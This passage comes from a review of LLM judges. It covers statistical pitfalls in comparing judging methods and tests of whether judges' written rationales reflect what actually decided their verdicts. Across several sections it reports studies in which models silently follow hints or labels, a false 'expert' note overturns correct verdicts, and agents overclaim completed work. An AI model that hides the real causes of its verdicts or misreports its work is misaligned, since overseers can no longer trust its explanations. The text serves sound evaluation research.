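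Pooling answers from several systems can also favour a judge that recognises the systems over one that assesses individual answers. Suppose people give one system's answers an average of 4 and another's an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each system. A judge that recognises the systems and gives every answer 4 or 2 accordingly has a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores, although it cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones by the same system. A second judge that assesses each answer's quality, but very noisily, might have a correlation of 0.50 within each system and 0.63 overall, so the pooled figure ranks it below the first. Perplexity did well on SummEval in much this way, because the benchmark mixes good systems with barely coherent ones. Reporting the correlation within each system alongside the pooled one avoids this mistake.

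### Chance and the paired test

Even with perfect labels, a small difference between two methods may be luck. Suppose both judge the same 500 items and one scores 2 percentage points higher. If they are both right or both wrong on 440 items, only the other 60 help to show which method is better, and those split 35 to 25.

If the methods were equally good, each of those 60 items would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares the split with what coin tosses would produce. If b and c are the numbers of items that only one method gets right, then

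$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{35 - 25}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 1.3$$

The 2-point gap is weak evidence, because sixty coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time.

At the same rates of disagreement, a 2-point gap would reach the significance threshold of 1.96 with about 1,150 items. But a study of that size would miss a true 2-point gap about half the time, because chance would often make the measured gap smaller. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 2,350 items. For a 3-point gap, the number is about 1,050, close to the minimum of 1,000 that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests after its example with a 3-point gap. Peng and colleagues' coding test had about 170 items. If the methods differed on 12 per cent of them, a gap would have to exceed 5 points to be significant, and none of the gains from polling in that test was that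 large.

For graded scores, the equivalent is to calculate the difference between the two methods on each item. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of the average difference as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{SD_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where SD_d is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of items. For the 500-item example, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2-point gap runs from −1 to 5.

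Some papers print a separate error bar for each method, which is much less informative than a paired test on the same items. If the methods in the example were 80 and 82 per cent accurate on separate sets of 500 items, z would be only 0.8, and reaching significance would take nearly 3,000 items per method. A paired test removes the variation in item difficulty that affects both methods. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired analysis can, especially when a model's answers vary a lot between runs.

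Label errors further increase the required sample. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the expected split in the example moves from 35–25 to 34–26, and reaching 1.96 takes about 1,800 items instead of 1,150.

### Several changes at once

A large, statistically significant difference between two methods' benchmark results may have nothing to do with reasoning or polling if the methods also differ in other ways, as ChainPoll and G-Eval did. Even a small change in prompt wording can matter more than either technique.

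In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges check 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Human annotators had marked an answer as a hallucination only if it contained something false. The judges were instructed to flag anything the short reference answer did not support under one prompt, and only contradictions and false claims under another. The table shows kappa against the human labels for two of the judges.

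| Judge | Writer of the answers | Flag unsupported claims | Flag false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama-3-8B | 0.306 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.240 | 0.766 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral-7B | 0.021 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama-3-8B | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral-7B | 0.693 | 0.706 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers by Mistral-7B, often because they added true details missing from the reference. Claude seems far better than GPT-5.4 with this prompt, but GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead on two of the three sets of answers with the second prompt. If a researcher used the first prompt for a direct judge and the second for a judge that reasons, the improvement from changing the prompt would look like a large gain from reasoning.

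The second prompt changed what counted as a hallucination, but it was also longer and more structured. Valjakka and colleagues therefore tested the two changes separately with GPT-5-mini, using a structured version of the first prompt and a short version of the second. Changing the definition improved agreement with people in both the short and the structured prompts, whereas adding structure made no detectable difference. Studies of reasoning and polling also need to separate the effects of changes made together.

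Worked examples in the prompt can also distort a score. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only how many of the judge's examples ended in yes. When most examples ended in yes, the judge accepted far more answers. This inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another without bringing the verdicts closer to human ones. Examples that mostly ended in no had no comparable effect. The paper recommends using a balanced set of examples and averaging over at least four different sets.

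The rating scale matters too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the toxicity of sentences under 12 combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two, so a test with only one combination could have made it look like the best of the ten or nearly the worst.

Methods also differ in cost, so a method that makes five calls should beat other ways of spending the same money. Counting calls does not measure that cost, because hidden reasoning can cost more than the visible reply. In the human rights study, GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,550 billed tokens on hidden reasoning and 960 to 1,340 on the text it returned. At the GPT-5.4 prices that Lail and Markham list, one verdict with a 1,000-token prompt and 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning costs about 3.3 cents, as much as 13 direct verdicts. An equal-cost test would compare that verdict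 with the average of 13 direct ones.

### Tuned prompts, familiar items and old answers

Researchers who try several prompts on a benchmark and report the best result are partly reporting luck. If ten equally good prompts each have an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best will score about 2.3 points above the average. The same applies to any setting chosen on the test items. Valjakka and colleagues used a cut-off on BertScore, a text-similarity measure, to decide which answers to flag. Kappa was 0.387 when they chose the cut-off on the same Llama-3-8B answers they tested it on, but 0.318 when they chose it on two-thirds of those answers and tested it on the remaining third, in rotation.

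A judge's training data may also include the benchmark, a problem known as contamination. This could hide a benefit from reasoning, because a judge that has memorized the right verdict can give it without reasoning. Using recent items helps only until models are trained on later data. Raina and colleagues used rulings published from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data run to the end of August 2025 and could include about half of the cases.

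Old benchmarks also use answers from old models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot or just different from those of current models. The effect of a judging method can depend on which model wrote the answers. When Valjakka and colleagues switched a Llama-3-8B judge to the prompt about false claims, its kappa rose from 0.227 to 0.470 on answers by Gemma-2-9B but fell from 0.278 to 0.218 on answers by Mistral-7B. All three models that wrote the answers were small and from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well the prompts would work on the longer answers of current systems.

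### A fair test of reasoning and polling

A fair test would run one judge model under four conditions, asking for either a direct or a reasoned verdict and using either one call or five. The prompts would use the same criteria, examples and output format, and would differ only in the instruction to reason. The experimenters would also have to count how many of the "direct" replies contain reasoning anyway.

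Five direct calls and five reasoned calls per item are enough for all four versions. The average accuracy of the five separate calls gives the single-call result, and combining their verdicts gives the polled one. The amount by which the benefits of reasoning and polling overlap is then

$$(A_{\text{reasoned},1} - A_{\text{direct},1}) - (A_{\text{reasoned},5} - A_{\text{direct},5})$$

where A is the accuracy of each version. A positive value means that reasoning adds less once the judge is polled. If the two differences in brackets vary independently, measuring the overlap takes about twice as many items as measuring either of them with the same precision.

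The comparison should also include two alternatives to a reasoned verdict: reading the direct judge's token probabilities, where the provider reveals them, and making as many direct calls as the cost of one reasoned verdict allows. It should cover both small and large judges.

The test should use recent answers from several current systems and report results separately for tasks that need calculation and tasks that depend on impressions. To detect a 2-point gap 80 per cent of the time, each kind of task needs about 2,350 items if the two methods differ on 12 per cent of them. Researchers would write the prompts, choose the statistic and set the rule for ties using a separate set of items, then run the final test once. Repeating all ten calls on a few hundred items would show how often the polled verdict stays the same, which accuracy doesn't measure.

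The calls for 2,350 items would cost about $85 at the same GPT-5.4 prices, assuming a 1,000-token prompt and a 150-token rationale. Human labels cost far more, at roughly $10 per item in Peng and colleagues' benchmark of long documents and coding sessions. But an item on which all ten calls give the same verdict cannot affect the comparison, whatever its correct label is. If the calls disagree on a quarter of the items, annotators have to label only those 590 or so, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate overall accuracy. The savings can pay for several independent labels on each item where the calls disagree.

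## Whether rationales state what decided the verdict

Comparisons of accuracy, however fair, cannot show whether a judge's written reasons determined its verdicts, so researchers change something in the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes. In these tests, adding a label such as "expert" to a response often changes an LLM judge's verdict, but the rationale usually doesn't mention the label. Such a rationale is incomplete, though the reasoning in it may still have affected the verdict.

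### How to test a rationale

Suppose a judge compares two answers and prefers answer B. A tester then adds "An expert wrote answer A" to the prompt, and the judge switches to A. A faithful rationale would mention the expert. If the rationale cites only A's clarity, it leaves out what changed the verdict, even if A is clear.

Researchers call the added line a cue or a hint, and they usually report how often rationales mention it when it has changed the model's answer. Verdicts can also change between runs without any cue, so the tester needs several runs with the cue and several without it. The cue can be relevant. For example, an expert's authorship might be a sensible reason to trust an answer, but a faithful rationale would still mention it.

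Another kind of test alters the reasoning itself. If the library judge writes "The passage contains nothing about seating", the tester can change this to "The passage mentions extra seating" and let the judge continue. A judge that relies on its reasoning should switch from NO to YES. If the verdict stays the same, the sentence probably had little influence. This test shows whether the reasoning affects the verdict, but it cannot detect a cause that the reasoning leaves out. It is also pointless when the rationale comes after the verdict.

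### Early tests on ordinary questions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known cue test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models difficult reasoning questions along with a cue, such as an answer attributed to an expert or worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. The models often gave the answer the cue pointed to, but their chains of thought justified it on other grounds.

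In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer multiple-choice questions from eight tests, then cut its reasoning short at different points or inserted a mistake. One question said that 30 per cent of people own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. Multiplying the two gives the correct answer, 7.2 per cent. When they changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

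The table shows five of the tests. The last two columns show how often an altered chain led to a different answer, averaged over the places where the researchers altered it. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Test | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | Effect of adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
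| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning affected the answers most in algebra, where it changed more than 60 per cent of them, and least on easy science questions. If judges behave the same way, a rationale that checks a calculation probably influences the verdict more than one that explains an obvious choice. On LogiQA, however, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

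Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from something other than the content of the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit probably did not depend on information encoded in the exact wording.

Larger models relied less on their reasoning. In seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, possibly because the larger model could already reach the answer without it. A stronger judge could therefore give better verdicts that depend less on its rationales.

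### Reasoning models and unmentioned hints

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran the cue test on models trained to reason at length, adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed rationale is not necessarily more faithful. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

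Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs, or 29 per cent. In those runs, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted these rates better than size did.

The acknowledgement rate depended even more on where Young looked. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. If a provider hides a judge's thinking, someone reading the final explanation could miss most of the evidence that a cue influenced the verdict.

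These rates depend on what counts as a mention. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses three categories. "The professor's suggestion points to B" counts as acknowledging the cue, "the answer is supposed to be C" is ambiguous, and "The evidence supports option C" does not count. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so differences of a few points between studies mean little. For one type of hint, agreement between methods (kappa) was as low as 0.06.

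### Reasoning that uses a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. A model's computation involves many processes at once, and a few sentences can describe only some of them. On this view, an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but not false.

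Experiments on three small models reproduced the usual finding. Roughly 80 per cent or more of the chains that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. A further experiment replaced the whole chain with three dots to test whether it had influenced the answer. Llama 3.2 3B then changed its answer in 58 of 95 cases on ARC Easy, where black squares marked the hinted answer. Gemma 3 4B did not change its answer in any of 83 cases on another test, where the hint was a professor's opinion.

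In another test, they trained a model to forget one step of its reasoning, then asked it the question again without letting it reason. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a faithful step, for every hint and question set. Gemma's rates were mostly much lower.

Their most informative test separates the influence of the hint itself from that of the reasoning it produces. They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing a hint and pasted it into a prompt without the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the reasoning is

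$$p(\text{no hint, hinted reasoning}) - p(\text{no hint, original reasoning})$$

For example, if pasting in the hinted reasoning raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.40, the reasoning alone accounts for an increase of 0.30. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. But the larger Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the prompt's metadata.

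Zaman and Srivastava show that reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning the hint behind it, but this does not make the reasoning a reliable account of what caused the answer. In one of their examples, a model that had seen a hint interpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstacles. This supported the hinted answer, but a reader would need to know about the hint to understand why the model chose that interpretation. Such an omission matters to someone auditing a judge, whether it counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

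They also found that a mention becomes more likely as the model writes more chains. At least one of 16 chains from Gemma mentioned the professor hint close to 90 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence of incompleteness, because the rate hardly rose for hints in metadata or black squares. However, probability alone could produce the same pattern. Gemma mentions the professor in about 18 per cent of single chains, so if chains are independent, a set of 16 will include a mention 96 per cent of the time. For metadata hints on ARC Easy, Gemma's single-chain rate is 0.4 per cent, so a set of 16 will include a mention only about 6 per cent of the time.

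The automatic detector that Zaman and Srivastava used to find mentions of the hint was also weak. On 100 hand-labelled cases, it had a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. These figures imply that people found about 16 mentions and the detector about 14, with only five in common. Zaman and Srivastava reran their tests, which alter the reasoning, using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results barely changed. This supports their finding that such chains can influence answers, but the detector remains a poor guide to which rationales mention the hint.

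### Labels that change a judge's verdict

Cue tests on judges have found even fewer mentions. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) added labels to 100 pairs of plain-language explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. When the first explanation was labelled "2025" and the second "1950", GPT-4o picked the first in 72 per cent of pairs. With the labels reversed, it picked the first in 42 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of its verdicts depended on the dates. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to favour texts labelled as written by humans over those labelled as written by LLMs. Neither judge mentioned any of the labels in its rationales.

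Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more types of label. The table gives results for the date labels. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first response when the labels switched places.

| Judge | Shift, explanations | Rationales mentioning dates | Shift, stories | Rationales mentioning dates |
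|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The dates shifted the choices of the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, by 71 points on the stories, but its rationales never mentioned them. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates when judging explanations, but the dates still swayed their verdicts. A rationale that mentions a label also doesn't prove that the judge used it. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its rationales for explanations, although switching those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

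*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) makes the same distinction with newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When these judges preferred an answer with citations, their rationales consistently described it as better supported or easier to verify. But some rationales for ties also mentioned the citations, so keywords alone could not show what had decided the verdict.

Both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues prompted the judge to give its chosen response first and its reason second. The results therefore apply to explanations written after the verdict and do not show how often a judge that reasons first would mention the labels. The effect of a label also depends on the task. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that LLMs' ratings of arguments stayed broadly stable when labels identified the author as a human or an AI, with or without chain-of-thought.

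### A false note to a judge with tools

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges still rely on labels when they can check the facts themselves. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and took the majority of three more.

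The note overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still gave the agent a failing verdict after seeing the note. Even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts.

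Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each changed verdict with the judge's original work. In 67 per cent of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then overrode it. A reader of the full record could see that conflict, but not the effect of a label the judge didn't mention. The classification is somewhat uncertain because Opus 4.7 was both a judge under test and the classifier that broke ties.

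The two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. Difficult cases may take longer and also leave judges easier to sway, so this doesn't show that investigating made them more susceptible. The note also led Sonnet to correct 30 per cent of its wrong verdicts, although only about a third of the helpful changes across judges came from better investigation.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

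Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges are harder to sway if they must commit to evidence before giving a score. The five judges were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 documents, one LLM wrote two summaries with the same content in slightly different words. The judges saw these pairs under four conditions: without labels, with labels attributing one summary to an LLM and the other to an older method that copies sentences, with those labels swapped, or with uninformative labels.

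The study compared three methods:

- **Direct judging** asks for a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Criterion-by-criterion CoT** asks the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- **Evidence-first judging**, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, asks for notes on the same four criteria, each supported by a quotation or a reference to the text. The judge then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change.

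In the main test, a judge gave its verdict with the labels swapped and then saw the corrected labels. The table shows how often it changed its verdict.

| Judge | Direct | Criterion-by-criterion CoT | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

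Going through the criteria made almost no difference here, but it made the judges more susceptible to style. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 9 to 14 per cent of criterion-by-criterion verdicts moved towards it, compared with 4 to 11 per cent of direct verdicts. When they gave it a more confident tone, 8 to 14 per cent of criterion-by-criterion verdicts and 4 to 11 per cent of direct verdicts did so. At most 2 per cent of evidence-first verdicts moved in either test. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give an assertive tone too much credit on criteria such as fluency.

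Results from a different kind of choice task also give reason to doubt that reasoning protects small models from bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought increased estimated position bias from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias grew stronger and reversed direction.

### How strong the evidence-first result is

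Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the main difference is too large to be due to chance in the choice of documents. With 1,000 pairs, a rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. It is much less certain that the result would hold for other tasks or larger judges.

The revision rates are hard to interpret. Under direct judging, Mistral and Zephyr picked summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, whether or not the labels were swapped before the verdict. Yet correcting the labels afterwards changed 76 and 82 per cent of verdicts. The judges may have treated the correction as a request for a different answer. The presence of labels did affect Mistral, which split its choices 550 to 450 without them.

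The evidence-first method may also have had low revision rates partly because of its design. If the notes stayed fixed when the labels changed, the judge had little new information to justify a different score. The printed prompt also shows the labels while the judge writes its notes, so a label could influence which evidence the judge selects. Fixing the notes would then preserve that bias.

Ties account for another part of the difference. Direct judging produced no ties, while evidence-first judging gave ties on 82 to 94 per cent of unlabelled pairs. Those ties were probably correct, since two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties. Criterion-by-criterion CoT gave ties on 71 to 84 per cent of unlabelled pairs, but when the judge saw swapped labels its rate fell to 7 to 21 per cent, while evidence-first judging stayed at 82 to 92 per cent. This stability is better evidence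 for evidence-first judging than the revision rates are, but a judge that called every pair a tie would look even more stable. The method needs a test on pairs with real differences in quality to show whether it can still find the better summary.

Tapwal and colleagues describe the criterion-by-criterion CoT judge as writing notes and scores before its verdict, but the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If they used that prompt, neither this method nor direct judging produced written reasoning before the verdict, which could explain why their revision rates were so similar.

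One of the study's main measures is the share of all movement that goes towards the labelled summary. This ratio is less informative than the counts behind it because it doesn't show how many verdicts moved. For Qwen with the original labels, the ratio is 1.00 for direct judging and 0.77 for evidence-first judging. Under direct judging, 290 of 1,000 verdicts moved, all towards the label, while under evidence-first judging only 10 moved towards it and 3 moved away.

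Some of the calculated figures also look wrong. The study measures how much an explanation changes as

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos}{2}$$

where cos is the similarity between numerical representations of the two explanations. It reports values of 0.75 to 0.81 when the verdict stayed the same, which imply similarities of −0.50 to −0.62. Explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should normally have a positive similarity, so these scores are not good evidence that the judges rewrote their reasons. In addition, the largest reported shift towards swapped labels, 0.666 for Qwen under criterion-by-criterion CoT, matches the raw counts for the meaningless labels instead.

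Other evidence on this idea is mixed. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested an earlier method in which a model answers parts of a question separately and then combines the answers. Adding mistakes to the reasoning changed the final answer most often with this method and least often with ordinary chain-of-thought, so the separate steps had more influence. But when Brown and colleagues required Sonnet 4.6 to cite specific evidence for each requirement of the task, the share of correct verdicts overturned by the false note fell only from 18 to 16 per cent. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced it to 5 per cent, although the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

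Sonnet could see the false note while it collected and weighed its evidence. A stricter version of evidence-first judging would use two separate calls. The judge would collect evidence notes in the first, without labels or earlier reviews, and produce the score in the second from those notes alone.

### Why five rationales can share one hidden cause

Polling does not test whether a rationale is faithful. Suppose an "expert" label gives a judge a 0.9 probability of choosing answer A on each call. A will then win a majority of five independent calls 99 per cent of the time. Each rationale might praise a different quality, such as clarity or accuracy, and together they might seem like five separate reasons to trust the verdict, but all five calls contained the same label. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the false note overturned correct verdicts even though each result was decided by a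 majority of three calls.

Reading more rationales can still help if some of them mention the cue. If each has an independent 18 per cent chance of mentioning it, as in the Gemma example, at least one of five will do so 63 per cent of the time. With a 0.4 per cent chance, the figure is only 2 per cent. Finding no mention in five rationales is therefore weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

Asking another model whether the rationale is correct may not help either. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. They rated the reasons 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness in 84 to 89 per cent of cases, but the ratings barely tracked how faithful the explanations were, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56. When GPT-6 Luna was instead asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, it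 separated explanations that would work from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.97.

Polling becomes useful when the tester changes the suspected cause between sets of calls. If A wins 90 per cent of polls when it has the "expert" label and 30 per cent when B has it, moving the label has changed A's chances by 60 percentage points, whether or not the label appears in the rationales. Repeated calls make that estimate more precise, but the test can only detect causes the tester thinks to vary.

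## What a reviewer can check

A rationale can help a reviewer decide whether a verdict is right even when it leaves out the verdict's real cause. Auditing a verdict involves four tasks: repeating it, tracing it to evidence, detecting that it is wrong, and finding the cause. A direct verdict, a rationale and a set of polls help with different tasks, and none of them reliably exposes an error that the judge makes every time.

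| Task | Direct verdict | Rationale | Set of polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verdict | One result to compare with a new run | Little, because the wording varies between runs | An estimate of how often the verdict recurs |
| Trace it to evidence | Nothing | Claims and quotations to look up | Several sets of claims, which may conflict |
| Detect that it is wrong | Nothing beyond the verdict itself | An argument to check against the source | A warning if the votes split |
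| Find the cause | Nothing, unless the reviewer changes the prompt and runs it again | Ideas about what to change | A more precise estimate of each change's effect |

A reviewer needs the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings to repeat a verdict. One matching rerun is weak evidence that the verdict is stable, since a judge that returns NO 60 per cent of the time gives matching verdicts in 52 per cent of pairs of runs. More polls give a better estimate of how often the judge returns each verdict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an AI agent that had left a review incomplete admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed to have covered everything. The judge was polled eight times on identical input for each of 774 cases and was unanimous in 91 per cent of them. Of the 69 cases with mixed verdicts, 43 were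 split between leaving out the gap and making a false claim, which suggests that the rubric should distinguish those two more clearly.

### A justification need not be the cause

Friel and Sanyal argue in a footnote that ChainPoll's rationales have value even if they are unfaithful. They reason that a chain of thought is still an argument someone could make for the verdict, and that a correct argument is useful to the reader however the model reached its verdict.

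A reader can check a judge's rationale against the source without knowing what happened inside the model. For example, anyone with the library passage can find out whether "The passage does not mention seating" is true. This is harder with long sources, because a reader has to read everything to confirm that something is absent, while one quotation can confirm that it is present. A careful reader would have to read all four documents to check the influenza rationale that Friel and Sanyal print.

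The defence fails when the reviewer is looking for bias. If an "expert" label made the judge prefer an answer, a sound argument for that answer does not help the reviewer predict how the judge will treat a bad answer with the same label.

Whether a rationale helps predict the judge's next verdict is less clear. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models saw a question, the first model's answer and a similar question that differed in at most two details. They then predicted how the first model would answer the similar question, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

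$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the accuracy of the predictions. Explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of the errors, depending on the model, so they do carry information about future answers. But 5 to 15 per cent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

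The same limit probably applies to judges, although these models were not grading other models' outputs. Rationales can improve a reviewer's predictions on average and still mislead the reviewer about a particular case. A reviewer who needs to know the judge's verdict on a changed item should run the judge on it.

### An audit record for one item

Suppose a developer keeps a record of how an LLM judge assessed the answer about the Harrow Street library. The record gives the judge's dated model version, "judge-2026-09-15", and its settings, which were a temperature of 1, hidden reasoning off and a limit of 300 output tokens. It also includes the time of each call and the full prompt with the passage, question and answer. Three of the five polls returned NO and two returned YES, so the majority verdict is NO, which is correct.

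| Poll | Verdict | Rationale | Quoted passage | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NO | The passage does not mention seating. | "a new reading room on the second floor" | The reason is correct |
| 2 | YES | The date and the reading room match. | "reopened in June 2021" | The judge ignored the seating claim |
| 3 | NO | The library reopened in July, not June. | "reopened in July 2021" | The quotation is not in the passage |
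| 4 | NO | The passage mentions extra seats, but not that seating doubled. | None | The passage mentions no seats |
| 5 | YES | The new reading room doubled the seating. | "a new reading room on the second floor" | The quotation does not support the claim |

Only one of the three NO verdicts has a sound reason. Polls 1 and 4 count as agreement in the vote, but they contradict each other about whether the passage mentions seats. A text search would catch the false quotation in poll 3. The reviewer can settle the rest by checking whether the passage mentions seating, a question that the vote count alone would not have revealed.

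A reviewer who sees only one rationale might get a very different impression. If the software picks one at random from the majority, the reviewer will see a false reason two times in three. Picking the most convincing rationale could be worse, because a false one may sound better than a true one. Galileo's documentation prints "one of" ChainPoll's explanations for an example with a score of 0. Every poll reached the same verdict in that example, but the other explanations may give different reasons for it. Showing one rationale from each side shows that the polls disagreed, but it can make a four-to-one vote look evenly balanced, so the vote count should appear beside them.

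Comparing the rationales can expose mistakes, at least in mathematics. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had a model compare an answer's explanation with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrite the explanation to point out where they conflicted. This helped LLM raters tell right answers from wrong ones on both mathematics benchmarks and for all three models tested, raising their accuracy, averaged over easy and hard items with right and wrong answers, by 2 to 8 percentage points. The method gave no consistent gain on factual questions, where the other attempts add claims that also need checking.

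A human and a judge can also agree on a score for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), scores from Claude Opus 4.5 correlated at 0.84 with average human scores. The researchers also asked which criteria justified each score. The judge's choices matched the human majority with an F1 of 0.69 on criteria for passing, but only 0.11 on criteria for failing. People may also disagree among themselves about why something failed, but a developer who fixes only the fault this judge names may often miss the one people see.

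A correct quotation doesn't show that the judge relied on it either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could spot outdated documents when they had both the texts and a separate record. When the record had gaps, judges missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the faults they had missed, but their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. An audit record therefore needs to include everything the judge saw, so that a reviewer can remove or change one input at a time.

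### Reasoning that the reviewer cannot see

The record above was produced with hidden reasoning off, but many current judges reason before they write anything visible. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes GPT-5.5 as using internal reasoning tokens before it produces a response. The judge may reach a verdict during that stage, before it writes the rationale the user reads. Asking for reasons before the verdict does not prevent this, so the visible rationale may be an after-the-fact explanation.

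Providers usually withhold the full reasoning:

| Provider or model | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's service | A summary, or no reasoning text at all, which is the default on many models |
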